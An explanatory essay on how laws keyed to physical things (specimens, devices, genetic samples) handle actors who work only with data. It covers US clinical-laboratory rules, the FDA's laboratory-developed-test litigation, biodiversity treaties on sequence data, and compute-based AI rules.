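# When laws that name physical things meet work done entirely in data, and what this means for AI laws

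## Why laws name physical things

Many laws apply only to people who handle a particular physical thing. A health agency licenses laboratories that take in blood samples, and customs officers have power over goods that cross a border. The fact in a law's text that brings someone under it is the law's *trigger*. A physical trigger works well as long as nobody can do the regulated work without the thing. In many fields, computers and networks now often let people do that work with only the information in a sample, product or machine. A *data-only actor* is a person or firm that does the regulated work by receiving, processing or sending data, and never handles the thing the law names.

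When some actors work only with data, courts, agencies and legislatures have to decide whether to stretch the old legal definition, rewrite it or leave those actors outside it. They have faced that decision over medical laboratories, genetic resources, imports, firearms and online gambling. They now face it over artificial intelligence (AI), where lawmakers and export-control officials have based rules on computer chips, the amount of computation that goes into a model, the files that hold a model, and the place where a developer releases it. People drafting AI laws can learn from the older fields, where others have already tried most of the obvious fixes.

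### What a drafter gains by naming an object

An object is easy to check. An inspector can enter a building, see whether a machine is there, count the machines, seize one as evidence and lock the door without judging whether the owner is careful or reckless. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) made the same point in *Rules and the Rule of Law* with the example of a police officer. An officer who must ticket anyone driving faster than fifty-five miles per hour only has to measure speed, but one told to "ensure safe driving" has to use judgement, and another officer may judge differently. A law that names an object works much like a speed limit, because the inspector only has to check for the object.

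Naming physical things also gives the public notice of what a law covers. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had moved an airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. Prosecutors had used a 1919 statute on stolen motor vehicles, which covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, reasoned that in everyday speech a vehicle is a thing that moves on land. He argued that people should have fair warning, in words they ordinarily understand, of what the law will do if they cross a certain line, and that a court should not widen those words on a guess that Congress would have chosen broader ones if it had thought of airplanes.

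### Words, purposes and proxies

A generation after McBoyle's case, the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. It is the best-known example in legal philosophy, and Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks it almost certainly came from McBoyle's case. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes are harder to classify. Hart argued that general words need a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use them to lay down rules. Around that core is what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, to which human invention keeps adding. Someone has to decide whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, and must rely on an idea of what the law ought to be.

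Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters at the core as well. Suppose local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is a vehicle, yet nobody can sensibly apply the rule to it without asking what the rule is for. Fuller's other example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train sits upright, snoring gently. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the statute covers the passenger but not the man with the blanket. If its purpose was to stop people from using the station as a bedroom, the literal reading gets both cases wrong.

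Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, built a general theory of such mismatches, and its main terms apply directly to physical triggers. A rule names a fact, but its makers care about the justification behind it. A legislature that sets the driving age at sixteen wants responsible drivers. Age is easier to observe than responsibility, so it serves as a *proxy*, meaning something easy to observe that a law uses in place of the harm or activity its makers care about. The fit is never perfect. The driving age is *over-inclusive* because it covers cases that its purpose does not, such as a careful fifteen-year-old, and *under-inclusive* because it misses cases that its purpose does cover, such as a reckless adult.

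On Schauer's account, a real rule gives officials a reason to follow its proxy even in a case where the proxy plainly fails. A rule they drop whenever its purpose points the other way is only a rule of thumb. Following a rule even where it fits badly can reduce errors, because officials who are free to depart from it will sometimes depart wrongly. A procedure that goes wrong six times in a thousand is better than one that goes wrong ten times, even if each of the six errors looks silly. Rules also settle who has the power to change them. A police officer may be right that one forbidden wiretap would do good, but most people would still not want police officers rewriting the law on wiretaps.

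Courts vary in how strictly they apply a law's words. The US Supreme Court once enforced a statutory deadline of "before December 31" against claimants who had filed on December 31, though the drafting was obviously a slip. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a grandson inherit from the grandfather he had killed, though the words of the statute on wills gave him the property. Schauer concludes that American judges treat a rule as binding unless they have a very strong reason to set it aside. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), Cass Sunstein favored more flexibility, with room for officials and private citizens to soften rigid rules.

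The count of six errors against ten holds only for a given state of technology. As more of the regulated work moves into data, a physical trigger misses more of the cases the law was meant to cover, while officials are no worse at judgement than before. The argument from errors therefore weakens each year. But the argument about who may revise the rule does not weaken, which is why a judge can agree that a definition has become foolish and still decline to change it.

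### Three kinds of physical trigger

Lawmakers have mostly used three kinds of physical trigger: materials that someone examines or uses, devices or goods that someone makes, sells or imports, and premises or equipment that someone operates in a given place. An invented two-line statute can show how each trigger stops working.

For materials, imagine a mining law:

> Whoever assays ore from public land must hold a licence.
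> To assay is to receive a sample of the ore and report which metals it contains.

A law that requires a licence to receive and assay samples covers every assayer as long as assaying means crushing and melting rock. Then mining companies begin to scan drill cores at the mine with a portable X-ray instrument and email the readings to an analyst in another city, who reports the metal content. The analyst can make most of the mistakes that led the legislature to require a licence, but the law doesn't cover the analyst, who has received no sample.

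For devices or goods, take a law on keys:

> No one may sell a key to a public building without a licence.
> A key is a piece of metal cut to open a lock.

Suppose a law requires a license to deal in keys. A key opens a particular lock because of the depth of its cuts, which a locksmith can write down as a short row of numbers. Someone could sell those numbers without a license, and the buyer could cut the key at home without the licensing office noticing, because it tracks only physical keys. The law would still cover an antique dealer with a box of old keys to a town hall that changed its locks decades ago. Its definition would now be under-inclusive, because it excludes the numbers, and still over-inclusive, because it covers keys that no longer open the locks they were made for.

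For premises or equipment, consider a law on lenders' records:

> Whoever keeps a credit register in the province must let residents correct their entries.
> A register is in the province if the cabinets that hold it stand there.

The register company scans its cards, rents storage on computers abroad and goes on rating the same residents. Once its cabinets are gone, it no longer has the duty. The company still depends on physical machines, but they no longer have to be near the people the law protects.

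In all three statutes, the legislature cared about something people did with information (an analysis, access to a building, a judgement about a borrower) but named the object that carried it. The object was a good proxy as long as it and the information could not travel separately.

### Four responses, and two ways to read a gap

Suppose the mining ministry finds out about the analyst. A court or agency can stretch the existing definition and hold that a person who receives readings from a sample has, in substance, received the sample. A court can also refuse to stretch it, as Holmes did with the airplane. The legislature can rewrite the definition to cover people who report the metals instead of people who receive the rock, though drafters disagree about how far a law should avoid naming technologies. If nobody acts, the analyst carries on without a licence.

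Which response is best depends partly on why the gap exists. The drafters may have pictured a furnace and never imagined a scanner, or someone may have wanted the definition to be narrow. Schauer illustrates the difficulty with a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign. Few people mind if a waiter narrows the rule by admitting a well-behaved guide dog. Using the sign to turn away bears and pigs widens the rule, which seems a larger claim of authority, however sensible the result. Under an old legal maxim, naming one thing excludes the others. If the legislature meant to exclude what it left out, a court has no gap to fill.

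The legislative record often fits both a deliberate limit and an oversight. Holmes observed that airplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody mentioned them in the reports or debates on the statute. He counted that silence, along with the careful list of land vehicles, in McBoyle's favour. A prosecutor could have argued from the same silence that Congress had not thought about airplanes. Other evidence can settle the point. Sometimes the people a wider law would cover asked for the narrow wording, for reasons a neutral observer might share, such as keeping research data free to move. Sometimes a court prefers the narrow reading because the wide one would give an agency control over data traffic in general. A fair judgement of any physical definition has to consider both what its purpose would cover and whether someone with the authority to set the limit chose it.

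### The terms that AI laws use

*Compute* is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run an AI model. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of steps used to make a model. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists limits on total compute and speed separately. The total is speed multiplied by time, so a cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) performs 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed that total in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

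Several governments use total training compute as a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that compute suits this purpose because it can be measured, detected and denied to others, and because few firms make the chips. Laws name machines and samples for similar reasons, but the resemblance is weaker in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. An inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot tell by looking at them how many operations went into a particular model.

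*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Together with the program that runs them, they make up the working model. Developers store weights as files, so anyone who copies the files has the model, and the owner still has it too. Unlike ore or keys, weights were information from the start, and no object ever carried them exclusively.

*Training* sets a model's weights, typically in one long, expensive run on many chips. *Running* the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing laws and rules that set a compute threshold and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The thresholds therefore leave out whatever an operator gains later by using more compute on each answer.

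*Distillation* is training one model on another's outputs, so that the new model gains abilities from the old one without anyone copying the weights. A small model can keep much of a larger model's performance this way, so distillation separates a model's abilities from the size of the original training run, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out. A developer who distils a model can therefore build a capable system with a modest FLOP total, having received only text or other output.

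A developer *releases* a model by publishing its weights or by letting customers send requests to a copy on the developer's own computers. *Internal use* is a developer's use of its own unreleased model. In EU law, *placing on the market* means first making a product or model available in the EU, and many duties depend on when that happens. A company can use a model on its own code and research for months before then, and *Beyond Training* notes that the EU's AI Act contains exceptions for internal use.

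## Clinical laboratories that never receive a specimen

American medicine has a real counterpart to the analyst who reports on ore without receiving any. A hospital laboratory can read the DNA of a tumor and send the resulting file to a company that works out what it means for the patient. The company never sees the tumor. Whether US law counts the company as a laboratory depends on a phrase Congress wrote in 1988, and the agency that applies the phrase gave two different signals about it in July 2026.

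### What the 1988 law covers

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA, 42 U.S.C. 263a) define a laboratory as a facility that carries out a biological, chemical or other "examination of materials derived from the human body" so that the results can help someone diagnose, prevent or treat disease, or judge a person's health. The matching regulation, 42 CFR 493.2, excludes facilities that only collect, prepare or mail specimens, so handling specimens does not by itself make a facility a laboratory. The definition mostly describes an activity and its purpose, and only the word "materials" ties it to a physical thing. That word caused few problems in 1988, because an examiner needed the blood or tissue at hand.

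A facility that meets the definition needs a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It must run a quality-control program and employ people with set qualifications under a responsible director. For all but the simplest tests, it must also admit inspectors and take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends it samples and checks its results against the known contents. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers these rules with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CMS also runs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, so the agency that decides which facilities count as laboratories also sets what Medicare pays for laboratory tests.

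The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) points out that the main regulations took effect in 1992 and have changed little since. It describes a general consensus, based on CMS guidance, that a "dry lab", a facility that only analyzes laboratory data, needs no certificate.

### One tumor and one file

When a surgeon removes a piece of a lung tumor and the clinic packs and ships the tissue, the clinic is not a laboratory, because it has only collected and prepared a specimen.

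Laboratory A extracts DNA from the tissue and runs it through a sequencing machine, which records millions of short stretches of genetic code as text. Because the laboratory examines material from a human body, it needs a certificate, and inspectors can check its chemicals, machines and staff records.

Company B downloads the text. Its software lines up the stretches against a reference human genome, lists the places where the tumor differs, and discards differences that look like machine errors. Its analysts decide which of the remaining differences matter and write in their report that the tumor carries a mutation that a certain drug targets. On the usual reading, B is a data-only actor and not a laboratory, because it received no material.

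The doctor reads B's report and prescribes the drug. Acting on the report does not make the doctor a laboratory either. Only A holds a certificate, and A's sequencing may have been flawless even if B's report was wrong.

B can make many kinds of errors. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee (CLIAC), a panel of outside experts that advised HHS, had a working group study the question. CLIAC's *CLIA Regulations Assessment Workgroup Meeting Summary Report* (2022) describes how such errors can happen. A company can leave a real mutation off the list, and whoever interprets the list later cannot know that it existed. A company that keeps no record of its own recurring errors can report mutations that the tumor does not have. Members thought that making the list was part of the test, even when someone else interprets it.

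Responsibility for B's work depends on who hires B, even when the patient and the software are the same. If A hires B and issues the final report itself, A must validate the whole process, including B's part, so an inspector can examine B's work through A's records. If a hospital instead buys the file from A and the interpretation from B, A can say that it delivered what the hospital ordered, and no certificate holder is clearly responsible for the report. The working group thought that the vast majority of laboratory directors lacked the training to review this kind of interpretation, so A's supervision may be limited even when A is responsible.

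CMS has a category for tests that several parties share, called *distributive testing*, but it doesn't help much here. The regulations define it as testing in which two or more laboratories share the same specimen, or a portion of it, to get the data for one final result. A and B share a file rather than a specimen, and only A is a laboratory. The working group complained in 2022 that the model did not accommodate software in the cloud, although laboratories already sent almost all of their high-volume sequencing data through cloud tools from companies without certificates.

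### A slide that a person or a program can read

The same question arises with images. A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue, mounts it on glass and scans it, and a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, opens the scan on a screen at home. "Facility" is a physical word too, and a home does not obviously fit it. CMS treats the home as part of the main site. Under its May 2023 guidance, a remote reader of digital images tests under the main laboratory's certificate, the laboratory's director remains responsible, and any enforcement action falls on that laboratory. This account comes from Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026), a blog post that the consultant Bruce Quinn wrote largely with ChatGPT. CLIAC had recommended the same arrangement in 2019, and in April 2022 it asked HHS to make it permanent.

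The rule is different for cytology, the study of loose cells such as those in a Pap smear. In September 2025 CMS gave laboratories until March 23, 2026, to obtain a separate certificate for every outside location where someone reads digital cytology images. Surgical pathology slides stayed under the older arrangement, according to the College of American Pathologists' *News and Updates*. The statute probably explains the difference. Congress passed CLIA after newspapers reported that overworked technicians had missed cancers on Pap smears, and it required cytology screening to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory. That requirement made it possible to supervise the technicians, but it now also obliges laboratories to certify home offices that receive images and no cells.

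Software can also read the scan and estimate the chance that the cancer will come back. If the laboratory runs the software itself, the score is part of its testing and its director must check that the software works. If the laboratory sends the image to a company that runs the software on its own servers and sells the score, the consensus on dry labs suggests that the company needs no certificate. The image and the medical purpose are the same as when the pathologist read the slide at home, but the pathologist works for a certified laboratory and the company does not.

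Many products fall in between. *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, lists software that moves urgent slides up the review queue, marks suspicious regions or takes measurements, as well as software that returns a diagnosis or a prognosis. A pathologist who looks at a region the software has marked still makes the diagnosis. The pathologist's contribution is much less clear when the software returns a recurrence score that no person could derive by looking at the slide. Innolitics tells its clients to establish who receives the data, who controls the software version in use, and who releases the final result.

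### Counting data as a specimen

To close the gap caused by the word "materials", CLIAC recommended in April 2019 that HHS issue regulations under which the word would include "all data derived from a patient specimen", such as images, genetic sequences and protein sequences. Under a companion recommendation, any site whose health-related work involves such data would count as a laboratory, unless it is an extension of a laboratory that already has a certificate. The working group endorsed both recommendations in 2022 and said that A and B should each hold a certificate.

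Some members thought the statute might already reach this far, because it covers materials "derived from the human body" and an image or a sequence is, in a sense, derived from the body. Stretching the old definition that way would be risky. An ordinary reader who sees "materials" thinks of blood and tissue, and Holmes's argument about the airplane would count against a wider meaning. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so CMS would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

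A definition of a laboratory would also be far too broad if it covered everyone who does health-related work with data from specimens. It would include a hospital's records department, the firm that rents it storage, and a doctor who types a cholesterol result into a risk calculator. The working group faced this problem when it discussed readings from home glucose meters, and it doubted that CLIA could cover clinical interpretation and follow-up. Its members also disagreed about what a certificate for B should look like. Some wanted a new type of certificate for companies that analyze data, and one suggested a new specialty within the existing certificates, alongside categories such as microbiology.

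HHS dissolved CLIAC in 2025 without having changed the definition.

### Two signals in July 2026

CMS took up the subject again in its proposed payment rules for 2027, more because of money than quality. Medicare pays for most laboratory tests from a price list called the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule, and patients pay no share of the cost. CMS proposed to take ten billing codes off that list and pay for them as "software as a medical service" under the hospital outpatient rules, with a parallel change for services outside hospitals. According to a July post on Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), the ten included AI analyses of pathology slides, recurrence scores and analyses of existing genomic data.

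CMS had practical grounds for taking the codes off the laboratory list. The companies' algorithms are trade secrets, and their costs are hard to establish by the methods the agency uses for ordinary tests. Software that analyzes CT scans does similar work, and CMS pays for it outside the list. But CMS had to explain why the analyses were not laboratory tests, and for that it relied on CLIA. It said that they "do not require laboratory services or entities, regulated by CLIA", as quoted in a protest letter from the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a society of laboratory scientists and physicians. Once a certified laboratory had produced the data, "any non-regulated entity" with the right software could do the rest, according to Quinn's July 7 post on Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). Quinn reads the statute as putting all clinical laboratory tests on the fee schedule, so that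 CMS could remove digital pathology from the schedule only by removing it from CLIA.

On July 16, CMS and CDC published a request for information on how to modernize the CLIA regulations (CMS-3485-NC, 91 FR 43586). Under the heading "Data-Only Facilities", the agencies wrote that such facilities had emerged, that some made medical-device software, and that people had asked CMS whether these facilities needed certificates. The passage, which Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) reproduces, mentions facilities that interpret genetic data, read digital images or calculate risk. The agencies asked what these facilities do to generate test results or help generate them. A companion section asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results, what part software plays in reading tissue slides, and how laboratories check the software and monitors. The agencies also asked about breath tests,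 which did not exist for clinical use in 1992. People are apparently unsure whether breath counts as "materials derived from the human body".

Within a few weeks, CMS told hospitals that a data-only analysis needs no CLIA laboratory and asked the public whether it needs one. Its 2023 guidance fits poorly with both, because it treats reading a digital image as testing. The three documents can be reconciled, since the 2023 guidance concerns a laboratory's own staff, the payment proposal concerns work that somebody else could do, and the request for information is not binding. But reading a slide would then be laboratory work if a laboratory's employee does it and something else if an outside company does, a distinction that makes no sense in a law meant to protect patients from wrong results.

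The laboratories objected to the payment proposal almost unanimously. AMP (2026) wrote on August 28 that data analysis is an inseparable part of a continuous testing service. It asked CMS to clarify that a laboratory includes facilities that produce and examine information obtained by analyzing materials from the body. Under that wording, the work would still have to originate with a specimen, but the laboratory would not need to possess it. Discoveries in Health Policy's *OPPS Rule* (2026), another post that Quinn produced with ChatGPT, summarizes the letters of several other groups. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), the trade body of the large testing companies, argued that turning a specimen into an image or a file does not separate it from the test. The Coalition for 21st Century Medicine added that raw sequencing data often have little medical use until an algorithm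 processes them. Most of the groups said that CMS should finish its inquiry into data-only facilities before settling the matter through prices.

These groups had money at stake as well as principle. Their members can bill Medicare directly today, and under hospital payment a hospital might have to bill for an analysis it never performed. But the most telling objection holds regardless of anyone's interest. CMS had used the tests' short official descriptions to pick out those with no new laboratory work. ACLA found that one of the codes involves growing tumor cells in culture, another requires the laboratory to sequence a fresh specimen from a relative or other comparator, and a third no longer existed. If three of the ten entries were wrong, the line between specimen work and data work is hard to apply even for the agency that proposed it.

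CAP's *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) summarizes the comments the college submitted by the September 14 deadline for the request for information. The college called CLIA an adequate baseline and asked regulators to keep the rules technology-neutral and leave the existing specialties as they are. It opposed new requirements for breath tests and specimen preparation. It said that pathologists interpret tests with help from software, and that a pathologist must oversee any AI a laboratory uses.

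CMS made the hospital payment rule final on November 3 and announced the final physician fee schedule a day later. *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the policies hospitals had fought, such as cuts tied to drug discounts, were softened but largely kept. Payment rules can move billing codes from one list to another, but they cannot amend the statute's definition of a laboratory, so whether data-only facilities count as laboratories remains an open question. The request for information did not change any duty. To require certificates, CMS would have to propose a regulation and take comments again, which Epstein Becker Green thinks possible within one to three years. Another law firm, Bond, Schoeneck & King, already tells clients that interpret results without handling specimens to prepare for oversight (*The Future of Lab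 Compliance*, 2026).

### When the test itself has to be an object

A company like B may also come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also names physical things, defining a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" or similar article with a medical purpose. A test kit that a manufacturer sells to hospitals plainly fits this definition.

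The dispute was over laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying a kit. The FDA had long maintained that these tests were devices but had mostly chosen not to enforce its rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that leniency in stages, adding to its definition of diagnostic products that they count as devices even when a laboratory makes them. The FDA reasoned that a laboratory combines instruments, chemicals and software into a system that does the same job as a commercial kit, and that a wrong result hurts the patient just as much.

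The laboratories described the same activity as a service. ACLA's *Comments on the Diagnostics Reform Request for Information* (2024), sent to Senator Bill Cassidy a month before the rule appeared, used the term "laboratory developed testing services". ACLA and AMP both sued, and the word "services" became central to the case. On March 31, 2025, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule. He reasoned that every noun in the definition of a device names a physical product, so "article", at the end of the list, must also mean a physical product. A laboratory-developed test is a procedure that trained people carry out, and the customer receives information. The machines and chemicals they use can be devices without making the test one, just as using a scalpel doesn't make an operation a device.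 Congress had also written a separate statute for laboratories, CLIA, which the judge took as further evidence that it had not left their regulation to the FDA. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the old wording.

Under CLIA, as CMS and the trade have usually read it, B is not a laboratory, because it examines no material from the body. If B sells its software to hospitals, the FDA can regulate the software as a device. Congress confirmed this in 2016, when it removed several kinds of medical software from the definition of a device but kept software that analyzes medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments. But if B keeps the software on its own servers and sells only reports, it can argue, as the laboratories successfully did, that it provides a service and has no article for the FDA to regulate.

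B might not win. Judge Jordan's reasoning relied on the fact that CLIA already governed laboratories, and B has no CLIA certificate. The FDA could also cite the 2016 amendment to argue that software is a device wherever it runs. But a company that does the most error-prone part of a cancer test should not have a respectable argument that neither law applies to it. B has one because CLIA is written in terms of specimens taken from the body, and the device law in terms of manufactured products.

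### Whether the same work should carry the same duties

The laboratories argue for a wider definition because a patient whose treatment depends on a report is equally exposed to a mistake at the sequencing machine and one in the software afterwards. CLIA makes A keep records, test its accuracy and put a qualified person in charge, and none of those duties requires having tissue. Accreditors have shown that inspectors can examine data work. CAP accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, and its inspectors may ask how often scans fail, what image quality a laboratory accepts, and how it resolves disagreements between two readings. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) asked CMS to specify how uncertified analysts would be regulated before expanding their role.

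Software firms have a stronger argument against needing a certificate than the laboratories acknowledge. If the FDA has reviewed a program, it has already checked that the program is safe and effective for its purpose. If a certified laboratory then uses the program, its director must validate it on local cases before reporting any result. On that view, certifying the software firm would add a third check on the same product. CLIA would also fit these firms badly, since much of it concerns specimens and the staff who handle them, and its regulations have no personnel category for someone who only analyzes data. CMS's own comparison also supports the firms' position, because a company whose software reads CT scans doesn't need a laboratory certificate.

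The reply works for a firm that sells a program and leaves the customer to run it. It is weaker for a firm that runs the program centrally, updates it when it likes and sends back conclusions. Innolitics, whose clients are such firms, warns them that the FDA judges a product, while CLIA governs whoever produces diagnostic information from human material. It says most companies that make AI diagnostics have treated CLIA as a detail of deployment. CAP adds that a laboratory cannot properly validate an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information as a trade secret. In that case, the customer's certificate gives the patient less protection.

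Some proposals fall between certifying everybody who handles the data and certifying nobody. According to Quinn's summary, the Digital Pathology Association would treat an analysis as laboratory work if a certified laboratory develops and performs it, and would accept other arrangements for software that different kinds of provider can properly use. ACLA suggested that Medicare keep paying for these analyses as laboratory tests, but only when a certified and accredited laboratory performs them. This would need no new definition of a laboratory, since the government can attach conditions to its own spending, but it would not help patients whose tests Medicare does not pay for.

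Congress could also settle both disputes at once. Representative Neal Dunn's Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026 (H.R. 8890) would place laboratory-developed tests under CLIA and outside the FDA's device law, according to a comparison that Quinn published with AI help. In exchange, laboratories would have to show that their tests are accurate and clinically meaningful, list them in a public database and report serious errors, and HHS could order a test to stop. The bill covers patient-specific digital laboratory data and software that runs outside the laboratory, so the statute would for the first time explicitly mention the kind of work a company like B does. Regulators would also have to ask the public at least every five years whether the CLIA rules need modernizing. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

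## Genetic resources and sequence data

Anyone can download the DNA sequence of a wild plant, animal or microbe from a public database without having to tell the country where the organism lived. Two treaties let that country refuse access and claim part of the profit, but both rights apply to physical samples.

### A bargain over samples

Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in 1992, and nearly every country has since joined it, though the United States has not. Under it, members control access to their own genetic resources. Article 2 defines genetic material as "any material of plant, animal, microbial or other origin containing functional units of heredity", and genetic resources as genetic material "of actual or potential value". A functional unit of heredity is roughly a gene. A leaf or a vial of bacteria fits the definition. A text file of the leaf's DNA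 sequence describes units of heredity, but it is hard to call the file material that contains them.

The Nagoya Protocol, which CBD members adopted in 2010, sets out the bargain in detail. A foreign researcher or company that wants to study a country's genetic resources generally needs that country's consent and must agree on what it gets in return, such as royalties, joint research or training. The country, for its part, is supposed to keep access reasonably easy. Other members must check that users on their own territory obtained consent. The poorer countries had pressed for this because foreign firms had often taken their seeds and microbes for nothing and sold the resulting products back to them.

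A country can enforce the bargain while it holds the samples, because it can withhold a collecting permit or stop a parcel at the airport. It cannot block access to a published sequence in these ways. A company that downloads the sequence can get much of what it would have wanted from the sample, without asking for the access that requires consent.

### A detergent from a hot spring

Suppose microbiologists from a European university collect mud from a hot spring in a country that is party to the protocol. They have the government's consent and a contract that lets them publish and promises the country a share of anything they earn. They find a new bacterium, sequence its genome and post the sequence in a public database, as scientific journals usually require.

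Six years later a detergent company wants an enzyme that breaks down grease at 70 degrees Celsius. Its software searches the database for genes that resemble those of known grease-digesting enzymes, and the bacterium's gene ranks near the top of the results. The company changes a few letters of the sequence to make the enzyme last longer, orders the DNA from a firm that makes it chemically, and inserts it into yeast, which produces the enzyme in steel tanks. The detergent sells well, and nobody at the company has handled the mud, the bacterium or any DNA taken from it.

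If the company had needed the bacterium itself, it would have had to get the country's consent to collect at the spring, or to take a culture from the university for commercial work. It would also have had to settle terms before starting research, and it would have owed the agreed share once the detergent was on sale. Because the company used only the sequence, the university's field trip was the only step that triggered any duty. The university has earned nothing, so it has nothing to share, and the company never signed a contract. A ban on publication would have given the country a claim against the university for posting the genome, but probably none against the company.

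Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) describes how drug, biotechnology and cosmetics firms use open genetic databases for free and profit from the results.

Some provider countries, where the organisms originate, say that the protocol already covers such a company. It defines the use of genetic resources as research and development on their genetic or biochemical composition, and a sequence is a record of that composition. It also extends benefit-sharing to "subsequent applications and commercialization", and the detergent could be a later application of the university's research. Those who disagree say that the composition has to be that of a genetic resource, which Article 2 defines as a kind of material. The two sides differ on whether the duty to share arises from using a genetic resource or from accessing it, and both can cite the text in support.

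The history of the Convention on Biological Diversity also doesn't settle whether it covers sequence data. GenBank, the best-known public sequence database, had been open for ten years when governments adopted the convention in 1992. They may have left sequence data out on purpose or overlooked it, as Congress may have done with airplanes in its 1919 law on stolen vehicles.

### Brazil defines the resource as information

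Brazil acted without waiting for the other members. From 2001, it defined its genetic heritage as information of genetic origin contained in samples. Law 13.123 of 2015 dropped the reference to samples and defined genetic heritage as information of genetic origin from plant, animal, microbial or other species, including substances from their metabolism. The law also replaced most advance permits with online registration. The maker of a finished product owes 1% of the product's annual net revenue, or as little as 0.1% under an agreement with the industry, even if the product is made abroad. Small firms are exempt.

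If the hot spring were in Brazil, the new definition would seem to cover the detergent company. But the law still describes access as research or technological development on a *sample* of genetic heritage, which is odd wording for information. Under a 2016 government decree, reading or consulting sequences in a database does not count as access, even during research. A company that goes on to build and test the enzyme is probably covered, but a lawyer has to read several provisions together to reach that answer.

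The European Union kept its rules to physical material. Its 2014 regulation on users of genetic resources repeats the CBD's definition, and the European Commission's guidance leaves published sequences largely to the terms of the provider country's contract. Other countries have moved toward Brazil's position. In a 2020 study for the CBD, Margo Bagley and colleagues found more than a dozen countries with some domestic rule on sequence data.

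Brazil's results so far are modest. The online register opened in late 2017, and the next year Ruy Alves and other Brazilian biologists complained that the law threatened basic research and teaching. The national benefit-sharing fund collected only millions of reais in its early years. This is partly by design, because firms pay only once a finished product is on sale, and many are exempt. The wide definition helps only if Brazil can find out that a sequence is Brazilian and that somebody has used it. Database records often lack the country of origin, and the government has little to investigate when a foreign company never registers.

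### A fund in place of a new definition

The CBD's members did not collectively change Article 2. In Montreal in December 2022, they agreed in decision 15/9 that users of sequence data should share the benefits, and they established a common mechanism with a global fund. They call the data *digital sequence information* (DSI), a placeholder term that they have not defined. They also accepted that tracking every sequence was impractical and that any solution had to be consistent with open access to data, which ruled out requiring a permit for each download.

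At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided who should pay for using genetic sequence data. The payment mechanism in decision 16/2, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), covers data that is publicly available and not already subject to a contract restricting its release or to another treaty's sharing rules. A company should pay if it uses such data directly or indirectly, belongs to a sector that benefits from it, and has three-year averages that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The listed sectors include drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and information services such as AI. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, where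 national law and circumstances allow.

The trigger is therefore now the company rather than the sample. The mechanism would cover the detergent maker because of its size and its general use of sequence data, even if nobody knew about the hot spring. Some AI laws use company size in a similar way.

An enzyme company with average assets of $30 million, sales of $80 million and a profit of $4 million misses the profit threshold but exceeds the other two, so it should contribute. One percent of its profit is $40,000, and 0.1% of its revenue is $80,000. The decision does not specify who chooses between the two, so the company will presumably offer $40,000. The profit rate gives the smaller sum whenever profit is less than a tenth of sales, and a company running at a loss could offer nothing. A rival with the same sales and profit but only $15 million in assets would exceed only the sales threshold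 and would not be expected to contribute.

None of this is compulsory. Companies "should" contribute, and governments are invited to encourage them. In February 2025 the members of the Nagoya Protocol only took note of the new mechanism, in a decision with the same title (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025).

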